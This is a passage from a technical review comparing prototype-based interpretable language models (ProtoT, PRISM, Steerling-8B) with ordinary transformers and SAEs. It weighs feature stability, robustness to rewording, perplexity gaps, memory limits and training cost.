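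By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on a model with 160 million parameters, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of each SAE's features still had no match in the other eight.

This test is easier than ProtoT's because only the SAE changes and the model under study stays the same, whereas retraining ProtoT changes the whole model.

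Features without a match can still have accurate descriptions. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active, but the feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a high naming score for a ProtoT prototype does not guarantee that its role will recur in another training run.

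*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly made up for the unstable features being active less often.

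Stable and unstable features also have different kinds of descriptions. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the unstable descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88. If the same holds for ProtoT, prototypes for word fragments would be less likely to recur than prototypes for phrases or topics.

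However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of the hidden space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Each SAE divides that region differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise separates how an SAE functions from whether its features are reproducible. Something similar could happen in ProtoT. One run might have one channel for COVID and one for other illnesses, while the next has one for epidemics and one for hospitals. The two pairs would carry similar information, even though no single prototype would match across runs. Comparing groups of prototypes would detect that similarity.

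### PRISM has no retraining test yet

Ley and colleagues don't compare PRISM models trained with different seeds, so we don't know how many of its prototypes would recur. They accept that models with a similar loss can predict through very different internal structures. This is part of their argument for the clustering losses, which favour readable structures. But those losses only pull each prototype towards a real hidden vector and each hidden vector towards a prototype. PRISM's prototypes start from random numbers, and many different sets of 16,384 prototypes could satisfy the losses.

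Findings on SAEs give reasons to expect both more and less stability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fel and colleagues that made SAE features more stable by anchoring them to real data, which resembles what the clustering losses do. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features, as PRISM does with its prototypes, depend more on the seed than an older design that penalises activity instead.

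Recurrence would be easier to measure in PRISM than in ProtoT. Every PRISM prototype has a logit signature, which can be compared between models that share a vocabulary. If one model has a prototype that favours "streams", "rivers" and "ponds", researchers can search another model's signatures for the same list. They could start with the PRISM models of four sizes that Ley and colleagues have already trained on the same web text with the same vocabulary. Comparing models of different sizes wouldn't isolate the effect of the seed, but a prototype that appeared at all four sizes would be a strong candidate for a stable role.

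### How ProtoT's output responds to rewording

For the rewording tests, Yordanov and colleagues made 3,500 pairs of sentences, 500 in each of seven categories. The original sentences came from Wikipedia, everyday dialogues and news reports. One pair changes "He was happy" to "He was glad", and another changes "Doctor Smith" to "Dr. Smith". A separate model checked that the two versions had similar meanings.

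The researchers compared ProtoT with the LLaMA model and two designs that, like ProtoT, avoid the full cost of self-attention. Mamba updates a fixed-size summary of the text as each token arrives, and DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. For each pair, they measured how far apart the model's two sets of next-token probabilities, $p$ and $q$, were. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

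$$JS(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \ln\frac{q_v}{m_v}, \qquad m_v = \frac{p_v + q_v}{2}$$

The sums run over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and rewording changes both to 50%, the divergence is about 0.10.

| Type of change | ProtoT | LLaMA | Mamba | DeltaNet |
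|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.013 | 0.636 |
| Typos | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.076 | 0.626 |
| Spelling | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.355 |
| Morphology | 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.667 |
| Contractions | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.831 |
| Abbreviations | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.144 | 1.066 |
| Punctuation | 0.398 | 0.174 | 0.443 | 0.580 |

(The scale is unclear, because the formula can't give more than 0.69, or 1 with base-2 logarithms, and DeltaNet has a score of 1.066. The order of the models should still be meaningful.)

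ProtoT is steadier than LLaMA on synonyms, typos, spelling and morphology, and less steady on contractions, abbreviations and punctuation. Their averages over all seven categories are close, at 0.185 for ProtoT and 0.173 for LLaMA. Mamba, which has no prototypes, is the steadiest in every category except punctuation, so a model doesn't need prototypes to be steady.

Two of the categories are doubtful tests of stability. The morphology pairs, where ProtoT has its largest lead over LLaMA, include changes from singular to plural, which alter the meaning. The punctuation pairs include sentences with and without a final full stop. A model should predict something different after "He left" than after "He left.", so the high divergence behind ProtoT's poor score there may be correct.

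A model's predictions could also be steady because it does not use or retain the changed word. To check, Yordanov and colleagues changed the gender, negation or number in a sentence, which should affect the prediction. ProtoT's predictions changed more than LLaMA's and Mamba's. The divergences were 0.037, 0.081 and 0.083 for ProtoT and 0.004, 0.028 and 0.022 for LLaMA. DeltaNet's predictions changed even more, but they also change a lot after harmless edits.

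Relative to how much it reacts to harmless rewording, ProtoT is in fact the most sensitive of the four to changes in meaning. Its average divergence for changed meanings is 36% of its average for rewordings, compared with 25% for DeltaNet, 10% for LLaMA and 5% for Mamba. This is a rough comparison, because the two tests use different sentences, but it is a point in ProtoT's favour. (The advantage isn't complete. LLaMA changed its top prediction slightly more often than ProtoT when a negation was added or removed.)

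### Do the prototypes make the output steady?

To find out whether the prototypes are responsible, Yordanov and colleagues ran each original sentence and recorded its routing weights, which determine how much tokens write to and read from each channel. They then ran the reworded sentence with these recorded weights in place of its own, a step they call clamping. The result is a score for "prototype-mediated robustness":

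$$\mathrm{PMR} = \frac{JS_{\text{base}} - JS_{\text{clamped}}}{JS_{\text{base}}}$$

If the predictions for the two versions of a sentence diverge by 0.20 normally and by 0.15 with clamping, the score is 0.25. A negative score means that clamping moved the predictions further apart.

| Type of change | Mean PMR | Pairs above zero | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.013 | 60.6% | 0.113 | 0.109 |
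| Typos | 0.001 | 53.3% | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| Spelling | −0.033 | 61.0% | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Morphology | −0.034 | 47.4% | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Contractions | −0.027 | 33.0% | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| Abbreviations | −0.093 | 59.6% | 0.417 | 0.415 |
| Punctuation | −0.000 | 55.4% | 0.398 | 0.322 |

Yordanov and colleagues read positive scores as a sign that prototypes contribute to robustness, and they note that in five of the seven categories, more than half of the pairs have a positive score. The mean scores support this claim only weakly. They range from −0.093 to 0.013, and only the mean for synonyms is clearly above zero, at just over 1%.

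The mean score can hide larger effects because it gives every pair equal weight, however small its initial divergence. Suppose clamping lowers one pair's divergence from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises another's from 0.010 to 0.015. The mean score is −0.125, although the average divergence fell by almost a quarter. This is probably why the mean score for punctuation is about zero even though the divergence fell by 19%.

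A positive score means that restoring the original routing brings the two predictions closer together, so the change in routing was helping to push them apart. It doesn't show that prototypes make the output steady. For punctuation, the prototypes' response to the rewording accounts for about a fifth of the instability. The score would be zero if the prototypes were perfectly stable, because they would route both versions identically and clamping would change nothing. It would also be zero if the prototypes had no effect on the output.

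Clamping may also put the recorded weights on the wrong words, because "do not" and "don't" can split into different numbers of tokens. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers aligned the two versions. Misalignment could explain why clamping helped in only a third of the contraction pairs.

A more direct test would compare each prototype's write weights in the two versions. The results would depend on the prototype's role. GPT-5.1 named prototype 21 in layer 0 for negative contractions such as "don't" and "can't", and all ten of its top passages fit. The write gate in that layer depends only on the individual tokens, so changing "don't" to "do not" removes the tokens the prototype responds to, as its name predicts. A prototype named for a meaning, such as mental health or illness, should respond about equally to both versions, and a rewording test would be most useful for prototypes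 of this kind.

### Similarity that people can't see

An image prototype's role can fail even when its examples look convincing. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues studied the kind of bird classifier that Chen and colleagues had introduced. They made a prototype for a bird's head respond most strongly to its belly by adding noise too faint for people to notice to a photograph. They also showed that image compression could change the similarity scores even when the photographs looked the same to a person. The network therefore didn't measure similarity the way people assumed when they looked at the matching patches.

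*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang et al., 2023) proposes two scores that address this concern. The consistency score measures whether a prototype picks out the same body part in different photographs, and the stability score measures whether it still picks out that part in a slightly noisy copy of the same photograph. A beak prototype that sometimes responds to a wing would score poorly on consistency, however good its best example looks.

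Ley and colleagues cite this work and acknowledge that prototypes can be fragile when internal similarity doesn't match similarity that people would recognise, but they don't run comparable tests on PRISM. A text version of the consistency score could test whether the passages that activate P3014, the prototype for bodies of water, all lead up to a word for one. A text version of the stability score could test whether P3014 stays active when "entering streams, ponds, and" is changed to "flowing into ponds, streams, and".

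PRISM's design makes the second check especially important. Only the 32 most similar prototypes are active in the largest model, so a small change in wording can replace one active prototype with another. The residual absorbs the difference, so the predicted word can stay the same while the explanation for it changes. Steady output, which the ProtoT tests mainly measured, would therefore be no evidence that PRISM's explanations are steady.

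## What the prototype designs cost in accuracy, memory and speed

Both designs predict text less well than ordinary transformers trained on the same data. ProtoT's perplexity is about 14% higher at the largest size tested, and PRISM's is between 5% and 15% higher, depending on the run. ProtoT stores very little about earlier text, so it needs few resources to process very long documents, but it falls further behind ordinary transformers as texts get longer. PRISM takes almost no extra resources to run, but it is either less accurate or needs extra training to make up the difference.

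### ProtoT against three other designs

Yordanov and colleagues trained ProtoT, LLaMA, Mamba and DeltaNet with the same width, depth and vocabulary on the same web text. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine tests of English.

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 25.8 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 |

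ProtoT's perplexity is 29.5 and LLaMA's is 25.8, so ProtoT typically gives the correct next token a probability about 12% lower than LLaMA does. ProtoT's perplexity is 14.3% above LLaMA's here, compared with 15.0% in a much smaller setting. Yordanov and colleagues write that ProtoT keeps its relative performance with scale "or even improves it". The first claim is fair, but the improvement is too small to mean much, especially since they mention repeated runs only for the smaller experiments.

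The models have the same width and depth but differ in size. The paper lists 12.2 million parameters for the small ProtoT and 6.7 million for the small Mamba, but ProtoT's count appears to include the vocabulary matrix twice and Mamba's only once. Without that matrix, LLaMA has 4.7 million parameters, ProtoT 4.0 million and Mamba 2.6 million. ProtoT's slightly smaller size may explain a little of its gap to LLaMA, but Mamba predicts better than ProtoT with a third fewer parameters in its layers.

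On GLUE, ProtoT is close to LLaMA at judging whether a single sentence is positive or negative (90.0% against 90.8%). It does much worse at rating how similar two sentences are, where it scores 66.2 against 78.3. On the other informative tasks with two sentences, it trails by 2.6 to 4.8 points. Comparing sentences requires a model to match words in one with words in the other, which self-attention does directly and a few running averages do poorly. The pattern isn't clean, though, because ProtoT also trails by 3.8 points on a test of whether single sentences are grammatical. (One task, WNLI, is uninformative. LLaMA, Mamba and DeltaNet all score exactly 65.1, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time.)

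### A memory worth eight tokens

Longer contexts should help a language model because they give it more text to predict from. To test this, Yordanov and colleagues trained the small models with contexts of 256 to 2,048 tokens. They also tried doubling ProtoT's width, its number of layers or its number of prototypes.

| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Change, 256 to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
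| LLaMA | 78.7 | 62.7 | 61.9 | −21% |
| Mamba | 86.0 | 69.3 | 67.8 | −21% |
| DeltaNet | 90.4 | 68.1 | 67.5 | −25% |
| ProtoT | 90.5 | 80.7 | 83.0 | −8% |
| ProtoT, double width | 91.6 | 70.3 | 70.2 | −23% |
| ProtoT, double layers | 88.8 | 71.6 | 71.8 | −19% |
| ProtoT, double prototypes | 91.0 | 76.3 | 76.1 | −16% |

At 256 tokens, ProtoT's perplexity is 15% higher than LLaMA's. At 2,048 tokens it is 34% higher.

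This is unsurprising given how small ProtoT's memory is. Each layer of the small ProtoT stores 32 averages of 128 numbers each, plus 32 masses, or 4,128 numbers in total. Each layer of the small LLaMA stores a key and a value for every past token, or 512 numbers per token. For both the small and large models, ProtoT's entire memory is about as large as LLaMA's memory of eight tokens. After 2,048 tokens, LLaMA stores about 250 times as much as ProtoT.

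Mamba and DeltaNet also have a fixed memory, yet they gain as much from longer texts as LLaMA does, so a fixed memory isn't the whole problem. With their usual settings, however, Mamba would have about twice as much memory as ProtoT, and DeltaNet about four times as much.

Three changes to ProtoT each double its memory, and all three help: longer averages, more layers that each have their own averages, and more channels. Yordanov and colleagues conclude that width is the tightest limit, and they suspect this is because they stored values at half the model's width.

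The three changes add very different numbers of parameters. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the layers, and doubling the depth doubles it. Doubling the number of prototypes adds only about 1%, yet it lowers perplexity at 2,048 tokens from 83.0 to 76.1, more than half the reduction from doubling the width. But a model with 64 prototypes per layer runs about a third slower than one with 32. Yordanov and colleagues chose 32 because more prototypes brought little improvement, but they based that choice on tests at 256 tokens, where memory matters least. They also tested full-width values only at that length, where perplexity didn't improve and the model ran 37% slower. Repeating that test at 2,048 tokens would show directly whether the half-width values are to blame.

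ProtoT gets worse between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, going from 80.7 to 83.0, which looks more like a training problem than an effect of its small memory. A model with too little memory should stop improving but not get worse, because it can always let old text fade at the same rate as before. The average document has 694 tokens, so either few examples reached 2,048 tokens or the researchers joined documents together, which would have meant fewer training updates at longer contexts. Comparing models at the same length is therefore safer than comparing one model across lengths.

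Yordanov and colleagues argue that the bottleneck matters less in practice because larger models have more capacity. The results for the wider model partly support this. But they trained the large ProtoT only with a context of 512 tokens, so its performance on longer texts is unknown.

### Looking up exact words

A model can have good average perplexity and still be poor at recalling specific details. Suppose a text mentions that a key is in drawer 47, and 300 tokens later the model has to name the drawer. Self-attention still has separate key and value vectors for "47", so a later token can retrieve it. A model with a fixed-size memory has to store "47" before there is any sign that it will matter, along with everything else that might matter.

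There is a hard limit on how much such a model can store. A memory of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible states. Two texts that leave it in the same state are indistinguishable from then on, so the model can't continue them differently. A text of $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ contains $n\log_2|V|$ bits, so exact copying of every such text requires

$$n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

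ProtoT has a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, so each random token contains about 14 bits of information. The large model stores 98,688 numbers across its 12 layers. At 16 bits each, that is about 1.6 million bits, enough in principle to store 113,000 random tokens.

ProtoT can't come close to this limit, because it can only add tokens to averages that fade at a fixed rate. After 300 tokens, most channels would hold only a faint trace of "47", mixed with hundreds of other words. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, so a model can often do without exact recall, but it still needs it for phone numbers, unfamiliar names, quotations and variable names in code.

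Yordanov and colleagues didn't test copying, lookup or exact recall. GLUE is a poor substitute because most of its inputs are only a sentence or two long. Perplexity is also a poor substitute because it averages over all tokens, many of which can be predicted from the last few words. Researchers could test recall directly by giving the model a list of invented names with random numbers, asking for one of the numbers, and varying the length of the list and its distance from the question. This would take very little computation on models this small. ProtoT would probably manage a short, recent list and fail on a long one, but it would be useful to know where it starts to fail. Researchers could also check whether the successful lookups go through channels whose names fit.

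### Does ProtoT write better text?

Yordanov and colleagues report that ProtoT "outperforms LLaMA on text generation", despite its worse perplexity. They took 100 prompts from their test data and compared the continuations of every pair of models, for a total of 600 comparisons. The judge, Gemma-3-4B-IT, an openly available Google model with 4 billion parameters, chose the better continuation or declared a tie. They showed it each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first text. They then converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. Mamba scored 1,042, ProtoT 1,021, LLaMA 975 and DeltaNet 962.

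A lead of 46 Elo points is small. With a rating difference of $\Delta$, the expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

which gives ProtoT about 57 wins out of 100 against LLaMA. An even match over 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 wins, so chance could easily produce a 57–43 result. The ratings also use each model's results against the other two, which makes them somewhat more reliable than this suggests, but the paper gives no margin of error.

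A more serious problem is that most of the published samples loop. In one, ProtoT repeats that "the risk of prostate cancer is higher in men than in women" until it runs out of space. In another, it repeats that prostate cancer is the most common cancer in men and women. LLaMA and DeltaNet loop on all four published prompts, ProtoT on three and Mamba on two. Four prompts are far too few for a ranking, and the researchers selected them for their overlap with the real continuations. Still, ranking the models by how rarely they loop roughly matches their Elo ranking, so the Elo ratings may mostly reflect how often each model looped.

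One of LLaMA's loops is a nearly exact copy of a sentence in the prompt about men with a family history of prostate cancer. The ability to copy earlier text is normally an advantage of self-attention, but here it may have lowered LLaMA's score.

Loops like these are typical of small models that always pick the most likely next token. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities usually prevents these loops, and it might change the ranking. A fairer comparison would use sampling, report how often each model repeats itself, and have people check some of the judge's decisions. The result is weak evidence that ProtoT writes better than LLaMA, and stronger evidence that a 14% gap in perplexity may not be obvious in the output of models this small.

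### When ProtoT is faster

ProtoT's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while self-attention's grows with the square of the length because it compares every token with every earlier one. On short texts, ProtoT is still slower. In training with 256-token sequences, LLaMA completed 55.1 steps per second and ProtoT 25.2. With larger batches, LLaMA was three times as fast. ProtoT needs about 16% less arithmetic for the same text, so the difference probably comes from software, since engineers have spent years optimising self-attention and nobody has done the same for prototype channels.

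On longer texts, Yordanov and colleagues measured how many times per second each trained design could process a whole text.

| Text length | LLaMA | ProtoT | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 100.5 | 38.7 | 35.5 | 43.5 |
| 8,192 tokens | 21.7 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 44.9 |
| 32,768 tokens | 2.61 | 2.78 | 2.55 | 27.8 |
| 131,072 tokens | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 9.4 |

ProtoT becomes faster than LLaMA at about 32,000 tokens and is three times as fast at 131,000. DeltaNet is 10 times as fast as ProtoT at 32,000 tokens and 14 times as fast at 131,000. Better software might narrow the gap between ProtoT and DeltaNet.

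ProtoT's speed advantage over LLaMA begins at 32,000 tokens, which is 16 times the longest context at which anyone has measured its perplexity and 64 times the context of the large model. That speed is of little use if the model retains information from only the last few sentences. The memory savings begin at very short contexts. A fixed-size memory could be useful on a phone or on a server that handles many conversations at once, and it also keeps the computation for each new token constant.

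### PRISM at equal data

PRISM's comparison with ordinary models is better controlled, because both use the same layers, optimiser, training schedule and number of training tokens. Ley and colleagues trained both kinds at four sizes on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the dataset ProtoT also used. They repeated the comparison at the largest size on Nemotron, a broader collection that includes code and scientific data. The last column is the difference in average score, in percentage points, across seven multiple-choice or yes/no tests.

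| Size and data | Ordinary perplexity | PRISM perplexity | Gap | Benchmark difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 9.8% | −1.3 |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 13.4% | −1.3 |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 13.6% | −2.1 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 4.7% | +0.1 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron | 15.50 | 17.90 | 15.5% | −2.4 |

In the FineWeb-Edu rows, the penalty is much smaller at 1.6 billion parameters, but this may not be due to model size. Ley and colleagues trained that model, which they call "a later stronger run", with different settings. The three smaller models have 8,192 prototypes, with 256 active for each token. The largest has 16,384 prototypes, with 32 active, and its clustering losses have half the weight.

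In December 2025, Ley and Adebayo published results from an earlier run, before the change, for the same four sizes. The figures for the ordinary models and the three smaller PRISMs match those in the later paper, but the largest PRISM had a perplexity of 17.06, a gap of 12%. Its parameter count implies that it had 8,192 prototypes, the same as the smaller models. With similar settings throughout, the gap was therefore about 10%, 13%, 14% and 12% from the smallest size to the largest, and showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew.

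The improvement to 4.7% suggests that better settings can remove more than half of PRISM's gap. The gap comes from the extra training losses, so halving the clustering weights plausibly explains the improvement. But Ley and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, and the 15.5% gap on Nemotron shows that the gap isn't always small at this size.

(Ley and Adebayo described PRISM as staying "within 5%" of ordinary models on validation loss. This is correct, but the loss is on a logarithmic scale, so a loss 4% higher (2.84 instead of 2.72) means a perplexity 12% higher.)

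Interpolating between the ordinary models suggests that one with about 300 million parameters would match the accuracy of the 760-million-parameter PRISM, and one with about 900 million would match the best 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM. Extra size helps less when a model trains on only 10 billion tokens, so these estimates may exaggerate how much accuracy PRISM loses. Still, the 760-million-parameter PRISM predicts worse than the ordinary model less than half its size.

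The benchmark differences are larger than they look, because random guessing would average about 36% on these seven tests. After training on Nemotron, the ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model averages 49.7%, about 14 points above guessing. PRISM scores 2.4 points lower, which is about a sixth of that margin.

### How much more training PRISM needs

Training PRISM on more text can close the gap. When Ley and colleagues continued training on Nemotron to 50 billion tokens, PRISM's benchmark average reached 49.75%, just above the ordinary model's 49.67% after 10 billion. Its perplexity was also slightly better, at 15.26 against 15.50. By this measure, PRISM needed four to five times as much training text, and therefore about four to five times as much computation, to match the ordinary model.

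This may overstate how much extra training is needed. Perplexity fell by 3% between 20 and 30 billion tokens but by 6% between 30 and 40 billion, although improvement normally slows as training goes on. That pattern would make sense if the rows are snapshots of a single long run, because a model often improves most when the learning rate drops towards the end. A run planned from the start for 30 or 40 billion tokens might have matched the ordinary model sooner.

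BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, also distorts the average. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and all of the 1.6-billion-parameter models score below that. PRISM's score varies between 53% and 61% from row to row. Without BoolQ, PRISM's average is within 0.1 points of the ordinary model's at 40 billion tokens.

On FineWeb-Edu, the best PRISM needed far less extra training. Its perplexity was 15.96 after one pass through the 10 billion tokens and 14.78 after two, and interpolation suggests that it would match the ordinary model's 15.24 after about 15 billion tokens. The extra training needed therefore ranges from about 50% to a few hundred per cent. These figures measure how much training PRISM needs to match an ordinary model that gets no extra training. No one has trained the ordinary model on 50 billion tokens of Nemotron, but with the same extra text it would again have had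 lower perplexity than PRISM.

### Small overheads, with one omission

The prototypes' direct effects on model size, speed and memory are much smaller. In the largest PRISM, 16,384 prototypes add 26.2 million parameters, or 1.7%. On one graphics card, this model trained at 40,400 tokens per second and needed 50.9 GB of memory, compared with 41,500 tokens per second and 49.1 GB for the ordinary model. The same number of prototypes adds a larger share of parameters to smaller models, about 10% in the 124-million-parameter model.

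PRISM gives the same output without its prototypes, so a company could compute them only for the answers it wants to inspect, with no overhead on the rest. ProtoT must always compute its channels, because information passes between positions only through them.

These figures don't include the storage needed to trace predictions to training text. With 32 active prototypes per token, storing their indices and activations, along with the next token, takes about 130 bytes per token. For 10 billion training tokens, that is about 1.3 terabytes, several hundred times the size of the model. The method also stores a summary of predicted probabilities, which this total excludes. Someone who wants only the prototypes' names and signatures doesn't need to store any of this data.

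### Is the price special to prototypes?

Much of ProtoT's loss in accuracy may come from its small memory rather than from the attempt to make the model readable. DeltaNet, which has no prototypes, predicts worse than ProtoT. Mamba has none either, and its perplexity is only 3% above LLaMA's, so a model with a fixed-size memory can lose very little accuracy. ProtoT's perplexity is 11% above Mamba's. That gap is a rough upper estimate of the loss from prototypes, because some of it may reflect Mamba's more mature design.

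PRISM's closest relative is Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It also comes from Guide Labs, the company where Ley and colleagues developed PRISM. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing from left to right. Like PRISM, it splits the final hidden vector into named parts and a residual, but the named parts are concepts instead of prototypes. An automatic labelling system marked the training text with about 33,000 concepts, and the model also learns three times as many unlabelled ones.

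Madsen and colleagues argue that this kind of legibility carries "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". They trained families of models with and without the concept module at four levels of computation, spanning a factor of about a thousand. The models with concepts improved slightly faster as computation increased, which the paper attributes to the fixed list of concepts hindering the smallest models most. The result supports the claim that the penalty doesn't grow within this range, and PRISM's roughly constant gap across model sizes is consistent with this.

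The evidence is weaker at 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, while the best-fitting curve from the small models predicted 2.61. That error of 0.11 corresponds to a difference of about 12% in perplexity, as large as the increase from PRISM at most sizes. With errors this large, we can't use the curve to tell whether the concept module raises a large model's perplexity by 2% or 15%.

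The benchmark results don't show how much legibility lowers accuracy either, because Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with models from other groups. It averages 51.6% on seven tests, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size, so they say it comes within about 10%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, which explains some of the difference. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores 33.6% against 45.4%, a wider gap, though the tests and models are somewhat different. Some of its weaknesses also have causes unrelated to legibility. For example, the training text contained little mathematics and code, and a schedule that masked too many tokens lowered its scores on general knowledge. The right comparison would be an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

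Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts, but the model lost enough ability that they put it back. In the finished model, the concepts, including the unlabelled ones, account for about 88% of the prediction. PRISM without a residual would probably lose accuracy too.

Stricter designs seem to sacrifice more performance or efficiency. The ParityTransformer, which gives its feed-forward blocks only readable features, needs 8 to 14 times the training resources to reach the same ability. The size of the sacrifice seems to depend less on whether the readable parts are prototypes, concepts or fixed directions than on how much information can bypass them.

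Guide Labs had to annotate more than a trillion tokens so that Steerling's concepts would have names from the start. PRISM and ProtoT need no annotated text, but the names of their prototypes are less certain as a result.

An SAE is the least demanding option for someone who only wants to inspect a model. It leaves the original model unchanged, so the model loses no accuracy, and the SAE can train on far less text (Yordanov and colleagues used only 100 million tokens). Prototypes therefore have to be clearly more readable or easier to edit than SAE features to justify a gap of 5 to 15%.

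### Far below the frontier

The large ProtoT has about 40 million parameters, judging by its dimensions, and the largest PRISM has 40 times as many. The longest PRISM training run took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Steerling-8B took $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, about 160 times as much, and some of the open models in its comparison took up to 16 times more than that. Those open models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

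At these sizes, a gap in perplexity mostly reflects differences in how well the models have learned grammar, common phrases and simple facts. It doesn't show how much prototypes would hurt a model's ability to write software or prove theorems, because neither design has produced a model that can do either. ProtoT is at particular risk of doing badly at these tasks, since both require referring back to exact names and symbols over thousands of tokens. PRISM avoids this problem by keeping ordinary self-attention, but its extra training losses might still interfere with abilities that appear only in larger models. Training one PRISM and one ordinary model at 8 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens would be more informative than extrapolating from the existing runs. Steerling's pretraining, at a similar scale, took about 161,000 GPU-hours, which is affordable for a company but not for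 most university groups.
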